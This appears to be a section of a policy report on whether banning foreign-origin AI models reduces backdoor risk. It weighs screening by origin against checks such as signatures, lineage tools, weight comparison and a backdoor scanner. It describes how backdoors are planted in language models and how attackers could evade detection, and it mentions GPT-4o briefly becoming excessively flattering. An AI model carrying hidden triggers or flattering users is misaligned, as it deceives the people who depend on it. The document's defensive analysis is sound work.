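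Federal testing may be more thorough for some American models than for Chinese ones. In August 2026 the White House told companies that open-weight models would stay outside its new voluntary testing programme, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If that's right, the programme would test leading closed American models but not their Chinese open-weight rivals. It would also exclude American open-weight models, which are the obvious choice for an agency that has to stop using a Chinese one.

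The government does examine some open-weight models separately. Earlier in the year, CAISI looked for companies that could host newly released ones for national security evaluations, according to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*.

An organisation can also apply an origin-type test and a security test together. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) describes a method for choosing models that sets several pass-or-fail conditions, including a sovereignty condition on control over where data is processed. In a trial with two models and 20 scenarios, one model fully met the sovereignty condition and had a good overall score. The method still rejected it for high-risk uses because an injected instruction had manipulated its output. The trial was tiny, but it shows that a model can pass a sovereignty test and still have to pass the others.

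The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories some protection from antitrust law in return for regularly publishing open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Buyers would learn more from a label based on that system than from the developer's country, although how much more would depend on what the evaluators looked for.

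Even a real audit can leave buyers too confident. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) warn that people usually trust a government stamp of approval, whether or not it deserves trust. An auditor could find nothing wrong with a developer's published data and code, but still be unable to confirm that they produced the released weights. Training is too expensive for most people to repeat, and repeating it for a frontier model wouldn't produce identical weights anyway.

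### Seals on untrustworthy websites

The best-known evidence that a trust label can mislead comes from websites. In the 2000s many sites displayed seals from TRUSTe, a private organisation that certified their privacy practices for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without seals among about half a million popular sites.

He judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

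| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

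For TRUSTe these figures were 0.17 and 0.38 per cent, so the seal was a bad sign. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sites that most need to look trustworthy are the keenest to get certified. TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

The seal also covered less than visitors may have assumed. TRUSTe's privacy programme had no rules about spyware or how much email a site could send, which were among the main things SiteAdvisor measured. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users treated the seal as a general sign of good practice. A buyer who takes "American" to mean "free of backdoors" would likewise be assuming that a label covers more than it does.

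The comparison with AI models is limited, because developers don't normally apply for a nationality the way websites apply for a seal. Adverse selection would matter more if developers could get the label easily, for example by setting up an American company to sell a lightly altered foreign model. GSA's condition about foreign control would make that harder. Edelman's figures also don't show that the seal made visitors less cautious, because he measured only how sites behaved.

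The BBBOnLine results suggest that a stricter label can do better. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. The difference could be due to chance, though. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman's estimate was that certified sites were more likely to be untrustworthy, but this result was not statistically significant. Careful checking was also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

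### Signed malware and SolarWinds

Software companies sign their programs cryptographically so that a computer can confirm who published them and that nobody has changed them since. A signature is much stronger evidence than a national label, but attackers still exploit the trust that people and machines place in it.

*Certified Malware*, a 2017 paper by Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș of the University of Maryland, found valid signatures on 189 of 325 signed malicious Windows programs. Some attackers had stolen a legitimate company's signing key, while others had obtained certificates by posing as real companies that didn't make software. The trouble they took to get a trusted name is an example of the bait effect.

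The same research found that antivirus programs often skip or relax their checks on signed files. Some stopped detecting known ransomware after the researchers copied a legitimate program's signature onto it, even though the signature wasn't valid for the new file. Because the researchers searched specifically for abused signatures, their figures don't measure how often signed software is malicious. The findings also don't show that signing is a bad idea, since it makes an attack harder for anyone who can't get a key.

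The SolarWinds attack of 2020 more closely matches the worry about domestic models. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold network management software to thousands of businesses and government agencies. Intruders whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into its systems and added a hidden back door to an update. SolarWinds then signed the update and distributed it as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the White House later said that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

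An origin rule would have approved SolarWinds, and its customers had the genuine file. The attackers probably chose the company because its software had wide access to important networks, not because it was American. More careful customers probably wouldn't have caught the update before installing it, since the malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks and avoided running where it detected security tools. The security company FireEye discovered the code months later while investigating a break-in on its own network. The attack is therefore only weak evidence that trust made customers careless, though it strongly supports the claim that a trusted domestic supplier can spread a foreign government's malware.

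### Autopilots, seat belts and taxis

Psychologists have tested complacency much more directly in experiments on automated aids. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People caught nearly all the faults when monitoring the engines was their only job, which suggests that people are more complacent when they have other things to do.

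Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar effect in 1999 with 80 students who monitored a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that the aid would have missed, compared with only 59 per cent for students with it. In later work, the same researchers reduced such errors by holding people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

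These experiments show that people can check less when they think something else is checking for them. A busy procurement officer with a list of approved suppliers is in a somewhat similar position. But the volunteers could see how well their system worked and adjust their trust. A user of an American model gets almost no such feedback, because a backdoor may never activate, so misplaced trust could last longer. On the other hand, reviewing a model once before use is a different task from watching dials for an hour, and a written checklist might prevent most of the drop in checking.

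An older dispute concerns whether people respond to safety measures by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths because drivers offset the benefits by driving less carefully. A later study of Munich taxis gave this idea some support. Taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as those without, and observers who didn't know which taxis had them rated the drivers with anti-lock brakes as less careful.

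Cohen and Einav, however, studied American seat-belt laws in 2003 and found that greater belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. Risk compensation therefore seems to vary with the measure, and even when it happens it may cancel only part of the benefit. Drivers also notice better brakes whenever they use them, whereas users cannot feel any effect from an origin label, so it could change their behaviour only by changing what they believe.

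### An experiment on model checking

A randomised experiment could settle most of this for AI models. Researchers would recruit engineers and procurement staff who choose models for their organisations, and ask them to decide whether a model is fit for a sensitive task. Every participant would get the same files and testing tools, but some would be told the developer was American, some that it was Chinese, and some nothing about its country. The unlabelled group would show whether the American label lowers scrutiny or the Chinese label raises it.

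Another group would see that the developer is American, along with a notice that the model had passed an official origin rule. Comparing this group with the one that saw only the country would separate the effect of government approval from the effect of nationality.

The files would contain harmless but detectable faults, such as a checksum that doesn't match or a chat template that differs from the developer's published version. Researchers would record which checks people ran, how long they spent, whether they found the faults and how much access they gave the model. They would also need to hide the study's purpose, since people tend to be more vigilant when they know a study is measuring their vigilance.

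The number of people a study needs depends on how large a drop in scrutiny would matter. In the first section's examples, the rule backfired only if the share of compromises caught fell from 60 per cent to below 50 or below 20, depending on the size of the foreign threat. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to reliably detect a fall to 50 per cent, but only about 23 per group to detect a fall to 20 per cent.

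To measure the budget effect, researchers could give teams a mix of domestic and foreign models and a fixed number of hours to review them. Some teams would work under a ban on foreign models, some under a preference for American ones, and some under no origin rule. The researchers would then compare how many hours the teams spent on each domestic model.

Testing the bait effect requires data from real attackers. Researchers could count the look-alike accounts and altered copies on Hugging Face that use American and Chinese developers' names, before and after a major origin rule takes effect, adjusting for each developer's popularity. If fakes increased only for American models, that would suggest attackers were responding to the label. The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, so anyone with records of Hugging Face from before that date could start the comparison now.

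## When does screening by origin reduce risk?

An origin rule can lower risk even if it makes people check the remaining models less carefully, as long as the foreign models it removes are dangerous enough. The rule's supporters have good reasons to think those models might be that dangerous.

### The case for origin rules

A government may be able to force a developer to cooperate. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the think tank CNAS, describes how this works in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and rules from 2023 give the authorities access to the training data and parameters of generative AI models. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has "the legal basis or political space to refuse" a request from the Communist Party.

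A developer that cooperates has more control than an outside attacker or a lone insider. It chooses the data, runs every stage of training and can test the finished model. If a backdoor has faded, the developer can plant it again before release.

An origin rule doesn't depend on finding the backdoor, so it works just as well against one that no test would catch.

A state might also do more damage with a backdoor than a criminal would. Criminals usually want money, and using the backdoor to get it may expose them. An intelligence service can leave a backdoor unused for years and then use it against many agencies at once during a war.

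There is also an argument for acting early, because waiting for proof of a backdoor could make removal much more expensive. According to the joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Drones from the Chinese company DJI had likewise spread to police forces, farms and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

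These arguments show that a Chinese backdoor is possible and could be very harmful, but not how likely it is. The chairmen say China is giving models away to make other countries dependent on them. If so, Beijing has a reason to hold back, because the discovery of a backdoor would drive those users off, and anyone with a copy of the file could keep studying it. But a government might accept that risk for a backdoor it planned to use only once, or expect to pass it off as a mistake.

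### A break-even formula

The first section compared one foreign model with one domestic model, but most organisations that use foreign models use domestic ones as well. Suppose that a share *x* of an organisation's models is foreign. Let *h* be the expected harm from a domestic model before any checks, meaning the probability of a compromise multiplied by the damage it would do. A foreign model's expected harm is *r* times as large. If checks catch a share *d* of compromised models from both groups, the average harm that gets through is

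*h*(1 + *x*(*r* − 1))(1 − *d*).

A ban replaces every foreign model with a domestic one and may change the share caught to *d′*. The harm that gets through is then *h*(1 − *d′*), so the ban lowers risk only if

(1 − *d′*)/(1 − *d*) < 1 + *x*(*r* − 1).

The left side is the factor by which the share of missed compromises grows. The right side is how risky the original mixture was compared with using only domestic models.

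In an example with invented numbers, an organisation uses 20 foreign and 80 domestic models. Two per cent of the foreign models and 1 per cent of the domestic ones are compromised, every compromise does the same damage, and checks catch half of the compromised models.

| Situation | Compromised models | Share caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1.2 | 50% | 0.6 |
| After the ban, same checks | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 |
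| After the ban, break-even | 1.0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| After the ban, much weaker checks | 1.0 | 20% | 0.8 |

With the same checks, the ban prevents one missed compromise in six. It does harm if the share caught falls below 40 per cent.

The result changes a lot if foreign models are much more dangerous. If *r* is 6, the ban breaks even when users stop checking altogether, and above 6 it lowers risk however little they check. In general, a ban can't backfire through lost scrutiny if

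*r* > 1 + *d*/(*x*(1 − *d*)).

The next table gives the break-even share caught for other mixtures, again starting from checks that catch half of all compromised models.

| Foreign share of models | *r* = 2 | *r* = 6 | *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% | Can't backfire |
| 60% | 20% | Can't backfire | Can't backfire |

An organisation that uses few foreign models gains little from banning them, so slightly weaker checks on the remaining models can cancel the benefit. If 5 per cent of its models are foreign and those are twice as risky, the ban increases overall risk once the share of problems caught drops from 50 to 47 per cent. A company that relies mostly on Chinese models has much more to gain. The House chairmen are worried about future adoption, and a ban that keeps the foreign share from rising to 60 per cent would reduce risk by more than today's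 share suggests.

If foreign and domestic models are equally risky (*r* = 1), any loss of scrutiny makes the ban harmful. Nobody has measured *r* (see the earlier section on base rates).

### How much difference a state backdoor makes

Because *r* includes damage as well as probability, a rare but disastrous backdoor can make it large. Suppose every model has a 1 per cent chance of an ordinary compromise that does one unit of damage, and foreign models also have a 0.1 per cent chance of a state backdoor that does 100 units. The expected harm is 0.01 for a domestic model and 0.11 for a foreign one, so *r* is 11. With that value, a ban in the 100-model example would lower risk even if all checking stopped.

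If the chance of a state backdoor is 0.01 per cent instead, *r* is only 2. No case has been confirmed, which is consistent with either probability, so people who agree on all the public evidence can still reasonably disagree about a ban.

The same foreign state may also be able to tamper with domestic models by poisoning web pages or recruiting an employee. Suppose such routes give it a 0.05 per cent chance of getting an equally damaging backdoor into any model, foreign or domestic. The expected harm rises to 0.06 for a domestic model and 0.16 for a foreign one, and *r* falls from 11 to about 2.7. The state now poses a greater threat, but a ban removes a smaller part of it. The ban would backfire if the share caught fell below about 33 per cent.

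Checks probably catch fewer state backdoors than ordinary compromises, which strengthens the case for a ban. If the extra 1 per cent risk in foreign models in the original example came entirely from undetectable state backdoors, the organisation would miss 0.7 compromised models before the ban instead of 0.6, and the break-even share would fall from 40 to 30 per cent. The worse the tests are at finding state backdoors, the less the organisation loses by relaxing them and the more it gains by excluding the developer.

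### Whose models get less scrutiny?

Anyone who argues that a ban does harm through false assurance has to explain why it would weaken checks on the domestic models an organisation already had. In the 100-model example, suppose the staff keep checking the original 80 domestic models as before but don't check the 20 replacements at all. They miss 0.4 compromised models among the original 80 and 0.2 among the replacements, for a total of 0.6, the same as before the ban. The ban would do harm only if the staff also became less careful with the original 80.

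A ban can also increase risk without making anyone feel safer, if the organisation had been checking its foreign models more carefully than its domestic ones. The team in the previous section had 100 hours and spent 16 on each of five foreign models but only four on each of five domestic ones. Suppose the foreign models were twice as risky as domestic ones, and a ban replaces them with five more domestic models. If the team spends its usual four hours on each of the ten domestic models, the undetected risk rises by a quarter. If it instead uses all 100 hours and spends ten on each model, the risk falls by nearly a third.

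RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) describes research that reached a similar conclusion about airport "trusted traveler" programmes, which give approved passengers lighter screening. Such a programme can improve overall security even if some attackers get into it, but only if the airport uses the effort it saves to screen everyone else better. A ban on foreign models leaves only domestic models to screen, so the saved hours would have to go into testing those. An organisation may also have less time for testing, since Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through paid interfaces.

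The formula also assumes that the ban removes every foreign model, which is unlikely if companies don't know what their products are built on. If 10 of the 20 foreign models stay in use as undeclared bases of American products, the organisation has 1.1 compromised models instead of 1.0, and the break-even share rises from 40 to about 45 per cent.

### Attackers who know the rule

So far, the domestic risk has stayed the same after the ban. But attackers can read the rule and may put more effort into domestic models.

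In the 100-model example, the ban removes 0.2 compromised models. If the attackers behind them compromise as many domestic models instead, the total returns to 1.2 and the ban achieves nothing, even if people check as carefully as before. If they compromise half as many, the ban still helps, but the share of compromised models that checks must catch for it to break even rises to about 45 per cent.

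A ban's value therefore depends on how hard the attacker's other routes are. A government that can give orders to its own developers has an easy route into their models. Recruiting someone at an American laboratory is slow and could cause a diplomatic crisis. Poisoning the web is easier, but the results are uncertain. Forcing an attacker onto a harder route is useful even if the attacker sometimes succeeds. But some other routes are also easy, such as uploading an altered copy of an American model from a free account.

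*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at MIT, makes a well-known argument that attackers can beat this kind of screening. It studied the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which American airports had used since 1999 to choose passengers for extra searches. The criteria were secret, but passengers could tell whether CAPS had picked them. A terrorist group could send members on harmless flights, see who was not picked, and use one of those people for the attack.

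In their example, an airport can search 8 per cent of passengers closely. If it picks them at random, an attacker always has an 8 per cent chance of a close search. If it picks 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random, an attacker who knows he doesn't fit the profile has only a 2 per cent chance. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a close search catches 75 per cent of attackers and the basic check catches 25 per cent. Random selection then catches

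0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29 per cent

of attackers, while the profiling system catches

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26 per cent

of those who are certain that it won't pick them. In simulations with various assumptions about how well the profile worked, it did worse than random selection once the group required four test flights without a search.

Terrorists can use test flights to learn whom airport screening flags, but attackers wouldn't need an equivalent to get around an origin rule, because governments publish which countries they exclude. A state with several ways to compromise a model is also somewhat like a terrorist group with several members to choose from, since each could pick the option that screening is least likely to catch.

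However, the result holds only if profiling uses up searches that the airport could have made at random. Looking up a developer's nationality takes very little time, so a ban needn't reduce testing. A ban also excludes the models it flags, whereas CAPS only sent the people it flagged for a search that might miss a weapon. The Carnival Booth argument is more relevant when officials use origin to decide which models to test. If a laboratory has enough staff for eight thorough evaluations a year and reserves six for Chinese models, an attacker has a good reason to choose an American one.

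Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, argued that the original analysis was too pessimistic. It assumed that a terrorist group had as many members as it needed, that the authorities couldn't connect them, and that nothing would make the group give up. They gave the example of a lone attacker who goes ahead only if his chance of success is at least 25 per cent. He has a 60 per cent chance of a close search, which would catch him 85 per cent of the time, while basic screening would catch him 20 per cent of the time. Without a test flight, he expects to succeed with probability

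0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41 per cent,

so he attacks. If he takes a test flight first, there is a 60 per cent chance that he learns the system has flagged him and gives up. The overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 per cent.

A foreign government might likewise abandon its plan if an origin rule blocked its easiest route and the others looked too risky, so attackers may not always switch to another route. This applies less to criminals who upload altered models, since they lose little if an attempt fails.

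Both papers found that better basic screening for everyone was especially valuable. When Chakrabarti and Strauss raised the share of attackers caught by the basic check from 25 to 40 per cent, random selection caught 42.8 per cent instead of 29. Martonosi and Barnett approximated the chance of stopping an attacker as

*Q* ≈ *p* + *Cε*,

where *p* is the chance that basic screening catches the attacker, *C* is the chance that the system flags the attacker for a closer search, and *ε* is how much that search adds to the chance of detection. Raising *p* by five percentage points raises *Q* by the same amount. With their guess that *ε* is 30 per cent, the profile would have to improve by almost 17 points to do as much. For AI models, *p* would be the chance that the checks applied to every model catch a compromise, whatever its origin.

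### The square-root rule

An organisation that does use origin to plan its testing has to decide how much more to test the riskier models. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studied a similar problem in security screening. One person in a population of *N* is a wrongdoer, and *p*ⱼ is the known probability that it is person *j*. At each stop, the screeners pick person *j* with probability *q*ⱼ and don't remember whom they have already searched. If *j* is the wrongdoer, finding them takes 1/*q*ⱼ stops on average. The expected number of stops is therefore

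Σ *p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ.

This is smallest when *q*ⱼ is proportional to √*p*ⱼ, the square root of the risk. According to Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist should be screened three times as often.

Picking people in direct proportion to their risk makes every term in the sum equal to 1, so the total is *N*. Picking people completely at random also gives *N*. Heavy profiling is no better than random selection under these conditions, because screeners repeatedly stop the same high-risk but innocent people.

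The square-root rule saves more tests when the difference in risk between foreign and domestic models is larger. Suppose one of the 100 models in the earlier example is compromised, and a test always detects it. If each foreign model is twice as likely as each domestic one to be the compromised one, finding it takes about 98 tests on average under the rule, compared with 100 under random selection. If each foreign model is nine times as likely, it takes about 75 under the rule.

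But a single organisation can keep a list of the models it has tested, which the screeners in this problem can't do. If its records are good and its tests are reliable, it should test each model once, starting with the riskiest, instead of using the square-root rule. This takes about 44 tests on average if foreign models are twice as risky as domestic ones, and 26 if they are nine times as risky.

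Screening by origin becomes more useful when either of those is missing. Agencies that don't share results may keep testing the same well-known models, as CAISI, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen all did with DeepSeek's. Sharing results would reduce this duplication. According to Mint, the House chairmen recommend shared evaluation infrastructure as part of a national initiative on American open-weight models.

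Tests for backdoors are also unreliable, so even an organisation with perfect records may need to test a model again. In a preprint of the same work, Press extends the rule to checks that detect a wrongdoer only with probability *s*ⱼ. The expected number of tests, Σ *p*ⱼ/(*q*ⱼ*s*ⱼ), is then smallest when *q*ⱼ is proportional to √(*p*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ). If two models are equally risky, testers should more often test the one in which a compromise is harder to detect. Press says the usual mistake is to search only where detection is easy. The formula assumes that each test gives a new chance of detection, but rerunning the same prompts on the same weights mostly doesn't.

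The best split also depends on how quickly extra testing reduces the risk missed. If foreign models are twice as risky, the team with 100 hours, five foreign models and five domestic ones misses the least risk by spending about 13.5 hours on each foreign model and 6.5 on each domestic one. If foreign models are more than about seven times as risky, the team should spend every hour on them. That works only while attackers don't know that nobody is testing the domestic models. Press's rule has the same limitation, because it assumes that the risks are known and stay fixed whatever the screeners do.

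### Bans, common standards or both

The House chairmen propose both a ban and an inventory of AI components. The ban would apply where a foreign government would have the most reason to use a backdoor. The inventory would help enforce the ban because it could reveal foreign base models that a product's seller hadn't mentioned.

Remler is equally concerned about the Chinese state, but none of his six recommendations is a ban. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release, and the Energy Department to run classified tests that try to make these models misbehave. He also recommends standard security tests for cloud companies that host models from "untrusted third parties". Most of this testing would still depend on origin. Remler says Western research and regulation have concentrated on American developers, and that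 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026. His complaint is about AI risk in general, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that public tests for sabotage have concentrated on Chinese models.

The Trump administration has considered measures short of a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relies on reporting by Axios, lists sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and new requirements and liability for American companies that host the models. The article adds that American AI companies would benefit commercially from restrictions. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models. He warned that scaring off the big cloud companies as well would "drive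 startups to sketchier providers". The foreign models would then stay in use, probably with worse checks.

Uren comes closest to arguing for a common standard, since he wants organisations to plan for hidden risks in models from any country. He also wants the United States to build competitive open-weight models instead of only obstructing China's.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. If he's right, voluntary checks won't protect against backdoors in Chinese models, which is an argument for banning those models. But the same companies would also neglect to check the American models that replaced them, so his argument also supports mandatory checks on American models.

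## Which checks work whatever the origin?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can check its files, ask what went into it, compare it with other models, search it for hidden behaviour and limit what it can do once it runs. None of these steps depends on the developer's country. It makes sense to take them in roughly that order, because the early ones take less work and give definite answers, while the later ones often leave doubt.

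### Hashes and signatures

The checksum described earlier is a hash, usually SHA-256. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can realistically make a different file with the same hash. If a download's hash matches the one the developer published, the user has exactly the file the developer intended. But an attacker who replaces a file on a web page can usually replace the hash beside it too.

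A cryptographic signature solves that problem. The developer holds a secret private key and gives everyone a matching public key. Signing a model takes five steps:

1. The developer hashes every file in the release, including the weights, settings and chat template, and lists the hashes.
2. The developer hashes the list and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature.
3. The user downloads everything, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.
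4. The user checks the signature on the list with the public key.
5. The user confirms, from somewhere other than the download page, that the key belongs to the developer.

A toy version of RSA, a common signing method, shows how the second and fourth steps fit together. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the list is 4. The developer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The user calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters a file and updates the list, the hash might become 5. The old signature still gives 4, so the check fails, and the attacker can't make a new signature without the private key. (Anyone could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody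 can factor.)

The next table shows what these steps catch.

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone altered the chat template in a re-upload | A hash doesn't match |
| Someone altered the template and signed the copy with their own key | The signature is valid, but the key isn't the developer's |
| An insider altered the weights after the developer signed them | A hash doesn't match |
| An insider altered the weights before the developer signed them | Everything passes |
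| Poisoned web pages got into the training data | Everything passes |
| An intruder stole the developer's private key | Everything passes |

A valid signature proves who published a model, provided nobody has stolen the signing key, but it doesn't prove that the model hasn't been poisoned. SolarWinds' customers received a properly signed update that contained Russian malware.

Signatures also don't help with most compressed copies, because compression changes the hash and the person who compresses the model is usually a stranger. A careful user can download the signed original and compress it at home, which takes some storage and computing time. Chat templates may be easier to control. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, so a hub could plausibly review them all and flag any new one. They write that open-weight models currently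 have nothing like the standards that let software companies trace a program from its source code to the download.

### Component inventories and the NSA's guidance

An AI bill of materials, the inventory mentioned earlier, can list a product's base model, adapters, datasets and software. A buyer can ask the supplier for one before downloading anything. In a paper from Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, distinguish six things worth knowing about a model:

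- who developed and released it;
- which earlier weights it descends from;
- where its training data came from;
- which other models generated or scored that data;
- who hosts and updates it;
- how it behaves.

A country label covers at most the first of these.

An inventory is most useful after someone has found a problem. When OpenAI discovered that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version, and every customer of the hosted service got the fix. Nobody can recall an open-weight model this way, as Casper and colleagues point out, so each user has to check whether they have an affected copy. With a good inventory, that takes one search. Few companies could do it today, since those that download models from Hugging Face and similar sites rarely record how they alter them, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit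 for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

Suppliers write their own inventories, so an inventory could leave out a Chinese base model, as Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did. Even an honest supplier can't list a poisoned page or an insider's edit it doesn't know about.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended inventories in its 2026 guidance on AI supply chains, a joint information sheet covering training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, the agency wants organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors and require bills of materials from them. The NSA recommends scanning software for malware, testing it and patching it. It also warns that models can contain hidden backdoors and malware, and advises organisations to use trusted sources,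 check that files are intact and keep a registry of verified models.

All of this applies to models from any country, although an organisation could easily read "trusted sources" as "American sources". The advice on models would also protect much better against altered copies than against a backdoor in a genuine release. That backdoor would already be in the file when it entered the registry, so later integrity checks, which only detect changes to the file, would miss it.

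### Lineage tools

If an inventory is missing or looks doubtful, a user can test a model's ancestry. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is a free tool that compares two models and scores how likely they are to share an origin. It compares their architectures first, which is quick, and then their weights if the architectures don't settle it. It also compares their tokenizers, which split text into units the models can process. A user can instead compare one model with a database of known base models, which had about 150 entries at launch.

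Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, and it classified 96.4 per cent of them correctly, according to Particle News' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*. It missed four related pairs, in which someone had distilled one model very heavily or made major changes to its structure. The published scores imply that it recognised 52 of 56 related pairs and raised no false alarms on the 55 unrelated ones. That's a good result, but 55 pairs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which would produce seven or eight false matches in a scan against 150 base models.

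Chang and colleagues tried a harder problem, using the Nemotron models from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia built some of these on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own base models, and it documents which. The researchers found each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours, the models most similar to it, and counted how many were Qwen models. They used both Cisco's kit, which compares weights, and VAIL's method, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs.

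| Base of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the right order, which would be very unlikely by chance. But the differences are too small to establish a single model's ancestry. With Cisco's method, a Nemotron model built on Qwen had on average about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, compared with nearly two expected by chance. Comparing a model directly with one suspected parent, as the kit normally does, should work better. Chang and colleagues also warn that models can resemble each other because they share an architecture, training data or a teacher. Nvidia used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, which may be why VAIL found more Qwen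 neighbours than expected around models with no Qwen weights.

A lineage tool can reveal a foreign base model that a seller hasn't declared, but it can't show whether anyone has compromised that model. Users of a hosted model can't run the tool because they don't have the weights.

### Comparing a copy with the original

Someone who has both a re-uploaded copy of a model and the developer's original can subtract one set of weights from the other. If the copy is supposed to be identical, any difference is a reason to reject it.

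Tanveer did this with the altered copy of Phi-2 described earlier. He measured how far each row of weights had moved and treated anything more than three standard deviations above the average as unusual. The largest change was 226 standard deviations above the average. The edit left almost nothing for behavioural testing to find, but comparing the weights made it obvious.

The comparison is much less useful when the copy is expected to differ from the original. Tanveer also compared a backdoored fine-tune and a harmless one with the Llama model that both came from. The largest changes were 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations above average, and both fine-tunes changed the same number of weight tables. His rule flagged both because it detects any large change, whether or not it is malicious.

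Compressed copies fall somewhere between these cases. If the compression rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step *δ*, an honest copy should satisfy

|*w′* − *w*| ≤ *δ*/2

for every original weight *w* and rounded weight *w′*. A bigger difference suggests that someone has done more than round. Unfortunately, some compression methods deliberately move weights further to preserve accuracy, and an attacker can try to keep every edit below the limit.

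Compression may also break a backdoor by accident. Tanveer tested this on three models with working backdoors, and rounding their weights to 8 or 4 bits stopped all three from producing the exact planted text. But he simulated the rounding instead of using the usual tools, and an attacker who expects compression could design a backdoor to survive it.

Users should compare every file, since the altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues built left the weights untouched.

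### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

If the developer's own release contains a backdoor, the user has no clean original to compare it with and has to search the model itself. The most promising public scanner comes from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to memorise the examples used to train a backdoor into them, and can be made to repeat those examples.

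The scanner begins by giving the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model often produces something like its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, collects phrases that keep turning up, and cuts them into candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate *x* in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score, which is roughly

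*γA*(*x*) + *δH*(*x*) + *ζD*(*x*).

*A* measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A real trigger tends to get little, as if the model handled it separately. *H* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a set response. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The other three symbols are weights that the researchers chose. The lowest scores are the most suspicious, so the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

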